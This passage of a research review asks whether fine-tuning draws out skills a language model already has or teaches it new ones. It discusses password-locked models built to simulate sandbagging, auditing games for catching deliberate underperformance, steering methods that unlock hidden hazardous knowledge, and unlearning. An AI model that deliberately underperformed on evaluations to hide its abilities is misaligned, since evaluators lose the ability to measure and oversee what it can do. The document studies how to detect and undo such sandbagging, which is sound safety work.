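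Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, recovered less. They raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level, probably because the locked models could not fully copy its mistakes. But the scores often stayed far below those the locked models reached with the password, and more examples did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test for dangerous skills.

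### When there are rewards but no demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tested two main kinds of reinforcement learning for situations where nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. In each round of expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. Fifty rounds required 32,000 graded answers. In each round of iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and learned to prefer the better one. Twelve rounds required 26,400 answers.

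Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining mistakes if the weak policy was good enough. Reinforcement learning worked less well on MATH, where a model that imitated Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution. It recovered nothing from models that imitated a fixed random distribution of tokens when locked, as Li and Liu's algebra predicts. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

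Supervised fine-tuning recovered the skill in the random-token models with only slightly more demonstrations than usual. A handful of examples could therefore be enough to recover a hidden skill that reinforcement learning cannot reach, so failure to obtain a skill through reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### The cost of undoing the lock

A brief round of fine-tuning had created these locks, and such changes may simply be easy to reverse. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this on a toy task small enough to train models on from scratch. Each input gave the names of two functions, out of a possible 32, and four digits. The model had to output the digits after applying the first function and again after applying the second. The weak policy treated half of the functions as if they left the digits unchanged. Some models learned the skill and the lock together from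 scratch, while others learned the skill first and were then fine-tuned to add the lock. The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. That is still a small number, but it means the number needed depends on how the researchers hid the skill as well as on the skill itself.

Training on bad answers partly restored the hidden skill in some locked models. *Hypotheses for what is going on*, a post by Roger, describes an experiment in which researchers locked a DeepSeek mathematics model by training it to imitate StableLM Zephyr 2B, a much weaker model. They then trained it for 200 steps on just two of the weaker model's poor solutions, and its score on other problems went up. Two poor solutions can hardly have taught it mathematics. Part of the explanation may be that the strong behaviour predicted some of their tokens better than the weak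 behaviour did, so learning those tokens favoured the strong behaviour. When the researchers left those tokens out of training, the effect was about half as large. Greenblatt and colleagues saw the effect on two of their four tasks and think it accounts for only a small part of the improvement from good demonstrations.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering the model's internal activity. They also built a tougher kind of locked model using circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts the internal activity behind chosen outputs. Prompting recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions for both kinds of model, but steering failed. In code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher models. They found that combining techniques helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have access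 to it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

Steering has since worked better than those results suggested. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded the internal activity of password-locked models with and without the password and found the direction in which the two differed. They then set the activity along that direction, at a few layers, to the value it takes when the password is present, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed amount. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered between 94 and 101% of the performance gap in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, matching fine-tuning without changing any weights. Two to five pairs of recordings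 were enough to find the direction.

In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value was about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose steeply. A direction found on grade-school science questions also unlocked answers to questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The lock in these models thus works like a switch that is largely separate from the knowledge it hides. The method is less useful for a tester who lacks the password, since it requires some record of the model behaving honestly. It also failed on a circuit-broken model, and in code generation it worked well only on models specialised for code.

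If a lock is a simple switch, the amount of fine-tuning needed to unlock a model depends mostly on how hard the switch is to flip, and little on how complicated the hidden skill is. A model that could prove difficult theorems might need no more fine-tuning to unlock than one that could only add. This makes password-locked models a good test of whether fine-tuning can remove a lock, but a much poorer guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to elicit a skill that has no switch.

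### Improvement in models with nothing locked

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect hidden skills by checking whether a model improves after a little training. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless a trigger was present, and the other three were not hiding anything. A second team had to identify which models were hiding skills. It classified one of the five correctly without training them, and two when it was allowed to fine-tune them.

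Their best method used one demonstration, in which a stronger model solved a problem from the test in question. They trained each locked model on it for many passes and kept the version that improved most. This fully recovered the hidden performance of both locked models, although the team ran out of time during the game and tried it on one of them only afterwards. Fine-tuning could also raise scores by more than the researchers had hidden. Oak, a locked model that underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, scored 13 percentage points higher on them with the trigger and about 35 points higher after training on a single demonstration. The gain from fine-tuning was therefore a poor measure of how much of Oak's performance had been hidden.

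The benign models, meaning those that nobody had trained to underperform, sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Gains at tic-tac-toe were much larger, often taking the model to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to repeat the winning moves in the demonstration. That one example supplied the answer, so anyone who counted only examples would have mistaken the gain for elicitation. The 10-point gains are harder to interpret, because a benign model may still have skills that its usual way of answering doesn't show.

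Transfer between tasks was less helpful here than Greenblatt and colleagues' results would suggest. Cedar, a locked model that underperformed on many tasks, improved by 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on one science answer. But Oak hardly improved on those exercises after training on other tasks. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B gained as much on the reasoning problems from one coding example as from one reasoning example. So training on other tasks may not recover a hidden skill if the lock is narrow, and it may considerably improve a model that has no lock.

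### Skills that nobody trained the model to show

Greenblatt and colleagues' most important caveat is that good answers may be more "salient" in their models than in natural cases, meaning closer to what the model would produce anyway. Locking trains the model on bad answers without the password and good answers with it. For MATH, the model was trained on good answers to about 5,000 problems over eight passes. A skill that pretraining left unused has had no such training. They expect that such a skill could take many more examples to bring out, and consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging.

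A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might differ too. Roger points out that if it had a skill beyond any human expert's, no training text would have shown it how to use that skill, so it would have to work out good answers by reasoning. It might also behave well in training and badly elsewhere. But Roger and Greenblatt note that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, which could make it easier to recover a skill from them.

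Roger suggests an experiment closer to the natural case. A model that is good at mathematics and Welsh is probably good at mathematics in Welsh, even if its training data contained very little of it. Researchers could train the model to do badly only at mathematics in Welsh, while preserving its other mathematical and Welsh skills, and then try to recover the combination. Unlike the password-locked models, this one would never have been trained to perform the hidden skill as a whole. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise propose hiding behaviour that arises from combining simpler behaviours, or behaviour that the original model produces only occasionally.

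Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, which resembles locking a skill. Roger notes that fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples can remove the refusals of a model that resists prompting. But this training had also suppressed behaviour that the model would otherwise have shown, whereas a base model that fails at multiplication in Khmer numerals was never trained to fail.

### From low cost to presence

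Experiments on locked models estimate how often the cost is low when a skill is latent. Anyone who sees a real model learn something quickly needs to know the reverse, which is how likely the skill is to have been latent given that the cost was low. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(latent | low cost) = P(low cost | latent) · P(latent) / [P(low cost | latent) · P(latent) + P(low cost | absent) · P(absent)]

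The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose that a skill is equally likely to be latent or absent before fine-tuning. Suppose also that a latent skill has a 90% chance of needing little training to acquire, and an absent one has a 30% chance. If the skill does need little training, the probability that it was latent rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If an absent skill has only a 3% chance of needing little training, that probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.015), or about 97%. Results on locked models would be the same in both cases, because they are evidence only about the 90% figure.

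The starting probability also matters. If the skill had only a 20% chance of being latent, the same evidence would raise that to about 43% in the first case and 88% in the second.

Greenblatt and colleagues' caveat about salience affects the 90%. If skills that nobody trained the model to show are harder to bring out, the chance that a latent skill takes little fine-tuning to recover might be more like 60%. The table shows the results with that figure, again using even starting odds and made-up numbers.

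| Chance of low cost if latent | Chance of low cost if absent | Probability latent after a low cost | Probability latent after a high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 3% | 97% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 3% | 95% | 29% |

Lower salience hardly weakens the inference that a skill was latent if it took little fine-tuning to produce, but it greatly weakens the inference that a skill was absent if it took a lot. With the 90% figure, a skill that takes a lot of fine-tuning was very probably absent, but with 60%, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that it was latent. Mistaking a latent skill for an absent one is the more worrying error for someone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability.

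The remaining number, the chance that a model can learn a skill it lacks from only a few examples, varies widely with the task. For tic-tac-toe against a predictable opponent, it is close to 100%. It should be much lower for MATH, where eight solutions cannot contain the methods needed for thousands of varied problems. Greenblatt and colleagues provide a rough check on this. To make the weak policy for MATH, they fine-tuned Pythia-1B on solutions to about 1,250 problems, and it remained very bad at the task, whereas the locked model needed only eight solutions to recover the skill. But Pythia-1B is also much smaller and was pretrained differently, so it may just learn more slowly. A fair comparison would need two models that differ only in whether pretraining gave them the skill.

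## What does it cost to teach something the model never learned?

Researchers have built models of the same size and design, some of which never saw a particular body of facts in pretraining. Those models withstood far more fine-tuning aimed at instilling the facts than models whose knowledge of them had only been suppressed. But a model can learn a single fact quickly, even when nothing suggests it already knew it. There is much less evidence about skills, where the gap could be smaller or larger.

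### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on an ordinary text collection. For the others, the researchers removed documents likely to contain hazardous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed between 8 and 9.4% of documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests outside biology, but they did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

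For comparison, the researchers used circuit-breaking, the method behind Hofstätter and colleagues' tougher locked models, to suppress the same knowledge in the unfiltered model after pretraining. They then fine-tuned all the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the suppressed models withstood. Other researchers have generally undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps.

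Another of their comparisons is more telling because the training text was not about the subject. The researchers fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia articles, and the suppressed knowledge quickly came back, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the articles taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, they can hardly have taught it to the suppressed models, which must already have had the knowledge.

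The filtered models were missing only the facts. They answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could read and reason about the subject.

Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of what these models saw in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not a very large amount. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to get, since the wider collection of questions and documents they drew on cost its creators more than $200,000. Because they stopped at 10,000 steps, the experiment doesn't show how much training the models would have needed to learn the subject, and a better method might need less. The comparison with the suppressed models is more reliable than the token count alone, because both went through the same training.

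Scores on such tests can also rise without any gain in knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. But when they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, scores on the remaining questions often rose, even though false documents should not teach true facts. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit shortcuts in the questions. A small, quick rise in a multiple-choice score is therefore poor evidence of either elicitation or teaching.

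Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did something similar with medicine, on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing individual medical tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. After token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Filtering affected larger models more, so tests on small models may understate its effect on large ones. They also report that filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training.

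### Facts that the training data cannot supply

If a model regains some knowledge after a certain number of fine-tuning steps, we can't tell from that number whether the knowledge was hidden or gone, because we have nothing to compare it with. Deeb and Roger (2024) describe this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* and address it by testing the model on facts that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

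They were studying unlearning, which refers to methods meant to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model. For each test, they assembled facts that the model knew but that didn't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, then fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157.

The model, Llama 3 8B, recovered most of those 157. Across three unlearning methods and three collections of facts from pretraining, its accuracy was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. That figure covers versions in which unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge, but the facts often came back even after much harsher unlearning.

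A model that learned perfectly from a single example could memorise all 628 facts, but it would still have to guess the rest, because the year of one event can't be inferred from the year of another. With four options per question, it would get about 39 of the 157 right by luck, and very rarely more than 55. The result therefore can't be explained by fast learning, the rival explanation that LIMA and the locked models left open.

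Deeb and Roger tested this with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these birth years and fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them. The best accuracy they could get on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

They also ran the opposite check, on facts they knew to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to hide some birthdays and still give others by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought it back to 83%. So the method gives a result close to chance when the facts are absent and a high one when they are present but hidden.

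A model that lacks the held-out facts is therefore very unlikely to pass the test. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the facts return 60% of the time if they were latent and 1% of the time if they were absent. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, seeing the facts return raises the probability that they were latent to about 98%. The probability was 67% in the earlier example, where 30% of absent skills took little training to learn.

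The test can show that facts are still in the weights, but it can't show that they are gone. For example, the model might store each fact in a different place, so that recovering some does not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger also taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. After two of the three unlearning methods, the birthdays mostly did not return. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove permanently. They tried only one such set of facts, but the result is a reason for caution about experiments that teach a model facts by fine-tuning and treat them as if they came from pretraining.

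### How much sooner a model learns what it half knows

Filtering and unlearning both create artificial gaps. Every model also has natural ones, and two studies have measured how quickly fine-tuning fills them.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions such as "Where is Paris located?" by whether PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, ever answered them correctly. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and called the fact unknown if none was right. Unknown facts made up 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown facts.

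The model learned the unknown facts substantially more slowly. Its score on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and by then its answers to other questions had got worse. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted its accuracy on new questions well:

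accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning a training set made up entirely of unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

The damage was mostly to facts the model had known. After 50 passes through unknown facts alone, it answered 55.8% of the test questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, down from 95.6% at the early peak. Teaching new facts can therefore do harm that a count of examples or steps doesn't include.

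This experiment also resembles Deeb and Roger's because the test questions did not overlap with the training questions. No version of the fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. On facts the model sometimes got right before fine-tuning, accuracy was 69.9% after training on other such facts and 60.1% after training on facts it already knew perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly improves how well a model uses what it knows, and that this involves more than style.

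Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured the difference. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 800 identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of medical signs in which ataxia, for instance, has the code HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the fact if at least one was correct. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 passes and recorded when it first gave each identifier correctly.

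| | Some latent knowledge | None detected |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a fact | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of facts per pass | 9.7% of facts per pass |
| Learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

(The paper's discussion section gives the last two figures as 100% and 60%, which are hard to reconcile with its average learning times.) The model learned the right answer faster the more often it had appeared among the 50 samples. When at least a tenth of the samples were right, the model learned the answer in one pass on average. Latent knowledge was still the strongest predictor after the researchers adjusted for how often each term and identifier appears in the medical literature, and it made a fact 2.6 to 2.7 times as likely to be learned at any given stage.

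The model learns half-known facts about four times as fast, a much smaller gap than O'Brien and colleagues found. This figure probably understates the real difference, because training ended with about 30% of the facts in the slower group still unlearned. Even so, the model is bound to learn some facts in the slower group faster than some in the other.

The percentages imply that the model showed latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 facts before fine-tuning. It learned nearly all of those, but it also learned about 515 of the others. Roughly nine in ten of the facts it learned were therefore ones it had shown no sign of knowing beforehand. Anyone who assumed that successful fine-tuning had brought out existing knowledge would have been wrong about most of those facts.

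Some of those 515 may have been latent, because "none detected" means only that the model had a low probability of giving the right identifier. A model that gives it 1% of the time has a 60% chance of never giving it in 50 samples.

A test on withheld facts supports the researchers' interpretation. They trained the same model on 400 identifiers from another list, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 400 more. The model initially got 379 of the withheld identifiers wrong, and it got 22 of those right at some point in training. These were concentrated among the 40 or so for which it had some latent knowledge, and almost none of the rest improved. But fine-tuning also caused the model to make mistakes at least once on 24 of the 43 identifiers, across both sets, that it had known at the start. Most of the 24 were in the withheld set.

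Neither study could choose which facts the model knew beforehand, so the facts it half knew may also have been easier to learn for other reasons, such as having more distinctive names. Filtering avoids this problem because the researchers choose what to remove.

### Large training sets and small adapters

If fine-tuning only selects among existing skills, a small change to the weights should be enough. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this at a much larger scale in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, either updating all its weights or using LoRA with matrices of different ranks. A higher rank lets LoRA make a more complex change but means training more parameters. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others used far smaller sets of questions and answers, repeated up to 16 times. The table gives the best scores,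 with LoRA at the highest rank they tried.

| Training data | Test | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code, 20 billion tokens | Writing short programs | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | Writing short programs | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

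LoRA could match full fine-tuning when trained on questions and answers, but not when trained on raw text. On code, it needed 20 billion tokens to get about as far as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion, and the gap grew with more data. The weight changes from full fine-tuning on raw code had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and their rank rose as training went on.

We would expect this if the model were learning a lot of new material, but it doesn't prove that it was. Llama-2 had seen plenty of code and mathematics in pretraining, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from learning something new. Biderman and colleagues also point out that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

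The same table gives a reason not to use the number of training tokens as a measure of how much a model lacked. Training on a set of programming questions less than 1/250 the size of the raw code, repeated a few times, raised the score much more than the raw code did. Biderman and colleagues attribute this to the questions being more like the test problems. The questions may have taught the model more, or brought out more of what it already knew, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

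Later work has largely confirmed that the result depends on the size of the training set. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on newer Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions or worked reasoning, provided it was applied to all the layers. Once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning but did not plateau. If a small adapter matches full fine-tuning, then, the training probably supplied little information relative to the adapter's capacity. The model may already have had the skill, or it may have had only a little left to learn.

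Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to the model's other abilities, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found this even when both methods had learned the new task equally well. But this result has held up less well than their finding that LoRA learns less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that the advantage depends on comparing each method only at the learning rate (the size of each update) that is best for the new task. When the researchers also varied that rate, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that had learned more and forgotten less than the LoRA one. Teaching a model something new causes some forgetting, but the amount depends as much on the training settings as on what the model lacked.

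### Why skills may not follow the same pattern

The clearest contrasts all concern facts, which are unusual in that general ability does not help a model work out, for example, which code the Human Phenotype Ontology gives to ataxia. The ontology has 18,961 concepts, so picking out the right one takes about 14 bits of information, and 800 such facts take about 11,000 bits. All of that information has to come from the training data, and twice as many facts need twice as much.

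Teaching a procedure can take far less training than teaching a body of facts. The rule for carrying digits in base 8 takes a sentence or two to state, and it covers every base 8 addition problem. A model that understands place value might work out the rule from a few examples, even if it had never seen base 8, because it already has most of the ability it needs and the examples only have to show which rule to apply. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had the general ability to answer biology questions, but that ability didn't help until someone gave them the facts.

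Traces of a skill can also remain in data that seems to lack it. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early models, on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French. Rathi and Radford recount that its developers could get basic French out of it. French involves a lot of arbitrary vocabulary, so it isn't purely a procedure, but the example shows how hard it is to be sure that pretraining left a skill out.

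Learning from little training may therefore be weaker evidence of latent knowledge for skills than for large bodies of fact. The tenfold gap in *Deep Ignorance* should not be treated as a general estimate of how much more training it takes to teach a capability than to elicit one.

A model can memorise almost any single fact with enough repetition, but standard fine-tuning on multi-digit multiplication stopped improving no matter how many examples it used. Some missing procedures may therefore take more training to teach than thousands of missing facts. The amount of training needed depends on how much of the procedure the model can assemble from what it already knows, and on whether the training method leads it to do so.

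Deeb and Roger could not see how to divide a skill such as coding into parts that reveal nothing about one another, so their test doesn't settle whether training elicited such a skill or taught it. A model that trains on some programming problems and then solves others may have already known how to program, or it may have learned during the training. The same doubt applies to the password-locked models that improved at geometry after training on algebra.

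O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data has not reliably made models harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They speculate that such behaviour needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove. If so, a model can learn a propensity with little fine-tuning, even if pretraining contained no examples of it.

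Many practical skills do include arbitrary details, which researchers can use to apply the held-out test. Suppose they fine-tune a model on programs that use half the functions in an obscure software library. If the model then correctly uses functions from the other half, whose names and arguments it could not have guessed, it must have learned them before fine-tuning. If it only gets better at arranging the functions it was trained on, the result is ambiguous. The test would detect latent knowledge of the library, but it would not show whether the model could already plan a program.

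## Can the information absorbed in training tell elicitation from teaching?

Deeb and Roger's held-out test works for facts that can't be inferred from one another, but few skills can be split into such independent parts. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning, which they call excess description length (EDL). EDL is small when fine-tuning brings out a skill the model already has, and large when the model has to build a skill from many unfamiliar parts. However, EDL depends only on how quickly the model's predictions improve, so it cannot distinguish a skill the model already had from one it lacked but could easily learn.

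### From surprise to information absorbed

If a model gives an answer probability p, recording that answer takes log₂(1/p) bits, as in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' compressed training sets, so surprising answers take more bits. The average number of bits over many examples is the model's loss, which fine-tuning is designed to reduce.

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model. Alice has a set of questions and answers, but Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model as hers. She could send him billions of weights, but she would send much less data by giving him the answers and letting him repeat the training. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it. Both then train on it in the same way, which keeps their copies identical, and Alice uses the slightly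 better model to encode the second answer. They continue until Bob has all the answers.

Some of the bits that Alice sends help Bob's model with other questions, while others only record details of these particular answers, such as an arbitrary choice of words. To separate the two, Donoway and colleagues subtract the number of bits that the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

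EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source.

The subtraction matters most for long answers. Encoding a worked solution to a mathematics problem may take hundreds of bits, but many of them go to phrasing that no amount of training could predict. Encoding the phrasing of the next solution with the final model would take about as many bits, so the subtraction largely removes them.

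If Alice and Bob go through the answers again, Alice has nothing more to send. Further passes can still increase EDL by lowering the final loss, but the compute they use isn't counted. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a single demonstration for hundreds of passes, and that demonstration would count only once towards EDL.

Other researchers have proposed similar measures. Surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts the lowest loss the model could achieve, which is usually unknown. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The simplest estimate of this structure is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is nearly the same calculation as EDL.

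### Two models with the same start and finish

Suppose two models each start with a loss of 6 bits per example and reach 1 bit after training on eight examples. The first learns everything it needs from one example, and the second improves gradually. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before each of the eight updates | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 5.8, 5.4, 4.8, 4, 3, 2 |
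| Test loss if training stops after two examples | 1 | 5.8 |
| EDL after two examples | 5 bits | 0.4 bits |
| EDL per example after two | 2.5 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Test loss after all eight examples | 1 | 1 |
| EDL after eight examples | 5 bits | 29 bits |
| EDL per example after eight | 0.6 bits | 3.6 bits |

The two models have the same starting and final losses, but the fast model's EDL per example falls from 2.5 to 0.6 bits, while the slow model's rises from 0.2 to 3.6 bits. The fast model's falls because the later examples add nothing to the 5 bits it absorbed from the first. Donoway and colleagues take a steady fall to indicate elicitation and an initial rise to indicate teaching.

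The slow model's EDL per example rises only until the model has learned everything it can. Further examples are then redundant for it too, and its EDL per example starts to fall. Researchers therefore need measurements from a wide range of training set sizes, including very small ones.

It helps to rearrange the formula. If the model sees each example once, and L(j) is its test loss after j examples, then on average

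EDL = 1·[L(0) − L(1)] + 2·[L(1) − L(2)] + … + n·[L(n−1) − L(n)]

An improvement of 1 bit adds 1 bit to EDL if it comes from the first example and 8 bits if it comes from the eighth. EDL is therefore the total improvement multiplied by the average position of the examples that produced it. Both models improved by 5 bits in total, but the average position was 1 for the fast model and 5.8 for the slow one.

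A low EDL may therefore mean only that the model hardly improved, either because it was already good at the task or because the training failed. So Donoway and colleagues judge the size of EDL relative to the improvement in performance.

### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues use simplified learners to work out how EDL should behave. In one case, the training answers are random. With four options per question, each answer takes 2 bits to send, so 100 answers take 200 bits. Even if the final model has memorised every training answer, it still needs 200 bits for the answers to 100 new questions, so EDL is zero. Researchers can use this case as a control. A clearly positive EDL means the model has learned something that carries over to new examples.

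It also means that EDL misses knowledge that doesn't generalize. The 800 medical identifiers that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used contain about 11,000 bits, but if the test set consisted of other identifiers, EDL would be close to zero apart from what the model learned about their format. EDL would be higher if the model already had partial knowledge of the test identifiers and fine-tuning elicited it. So for unrelated facts, a higher EDL is evidence that the knowledge was latent, which reverses the usual interpretation.

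A second toy model shows why one example can be enough. A base model might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose it has eight equally likely ways of responding, each giving a different answer. The first training example then takes 3 bits to send, and it settles how the model should respond to every later question. The number of bits depends on the number of candidates, not their difficulty, so picking out the ability to prove theorems from eight candidates would take 3 bits too.

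Donoway and colleagues also argue that even a yes-or-no answer can remove far more bits of uncertainty than it adds to EDL. This is wrong for the learner they describe, which predicts by averaging over the rules it still considers possible. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of one in eight. Encoding that answer takes 3 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty it removes. A surprising yes-or-no answer can supply more than one bit, but the average is at most one bit.

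EDL also depends on how often a skill is useful. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. A model could therefore learn a rare but dangerous skill with hardly any effect on EDL, and researchers could miss it unless they tested that skill separately.

The toy model for teaching has a skill made up of K separate parts. Each training example shows one part at random, and the model's loss on a part falls by Δ bits once it has seen it. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

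EDL ≈ KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With 100 parts and a Δ of 5 bits, EDL per example is about a quarter of a bit after 10 examples, 1.5 bits after 179 and half a bit after 1,000. The model's loss on the early examples is high, but training on them does little to reduce the test loss because most test questions involve parts that haven't yet appeared in training. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per part, when training has covered roughly five-sixths of the parts. Later examples mostly repeat parts already covered.

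The position of this peak depends on how many parts are missing. A skill with five missing parts would peak after fewer than ten examples. If the smallest training set in an experiment had 16 examples, the researchers would see only the decline after the peak and would conclude that the skill was latent, even though every part of it was new.

Learning the answer format can cause the same mistake in a longer run. Suppose the model learns the format from the first example, saving 3 bits, but doesn't start learning the skill until the twentieth. EDL per example falls from 3 bits after one example to 0.3 bits after ten. This decline looks like elicitation, and the rise that would indicate teaching comes only later. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

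### Experiments with real models

*Bits That Count*, the companion to the theoretical paper, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which has 1 billion. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

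When a model already had the skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew in cases of elicitation, and rose at first in cases of teaching. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, EDL dropped to nearly zero, so it was measuring something the models had learned about the task and not just the amount of training.

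These comparisons depend on knowing which skills were already latent, so the researchers taught some models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before measuring EDL on the target task. This reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. EDL per example now fell as the training set grew, instead of rising as it had before.

The best evidence for EDL comes from teaching the model the skill first, because this comes close to the comparison that the experiments on locked models lacked. The target task stays the same and only the model's earlier training changes. The model needed much more information when it lacked the skill than when it already had it.

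The saving doesn't include what the model absorbed in the earlier training. As with SmolLM3's post-training, some of the information needed for the task was already in the weights when the measurement began. The model had also been trained on the skill explicitly and recently, so Greenblatt and colleagues' caveat about salience applies too. Multiplication is hard for language models to learn, so the 10- to 100-fold difference may be much smaller for absent skills that they learn easily.

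### How much an adapter can hold

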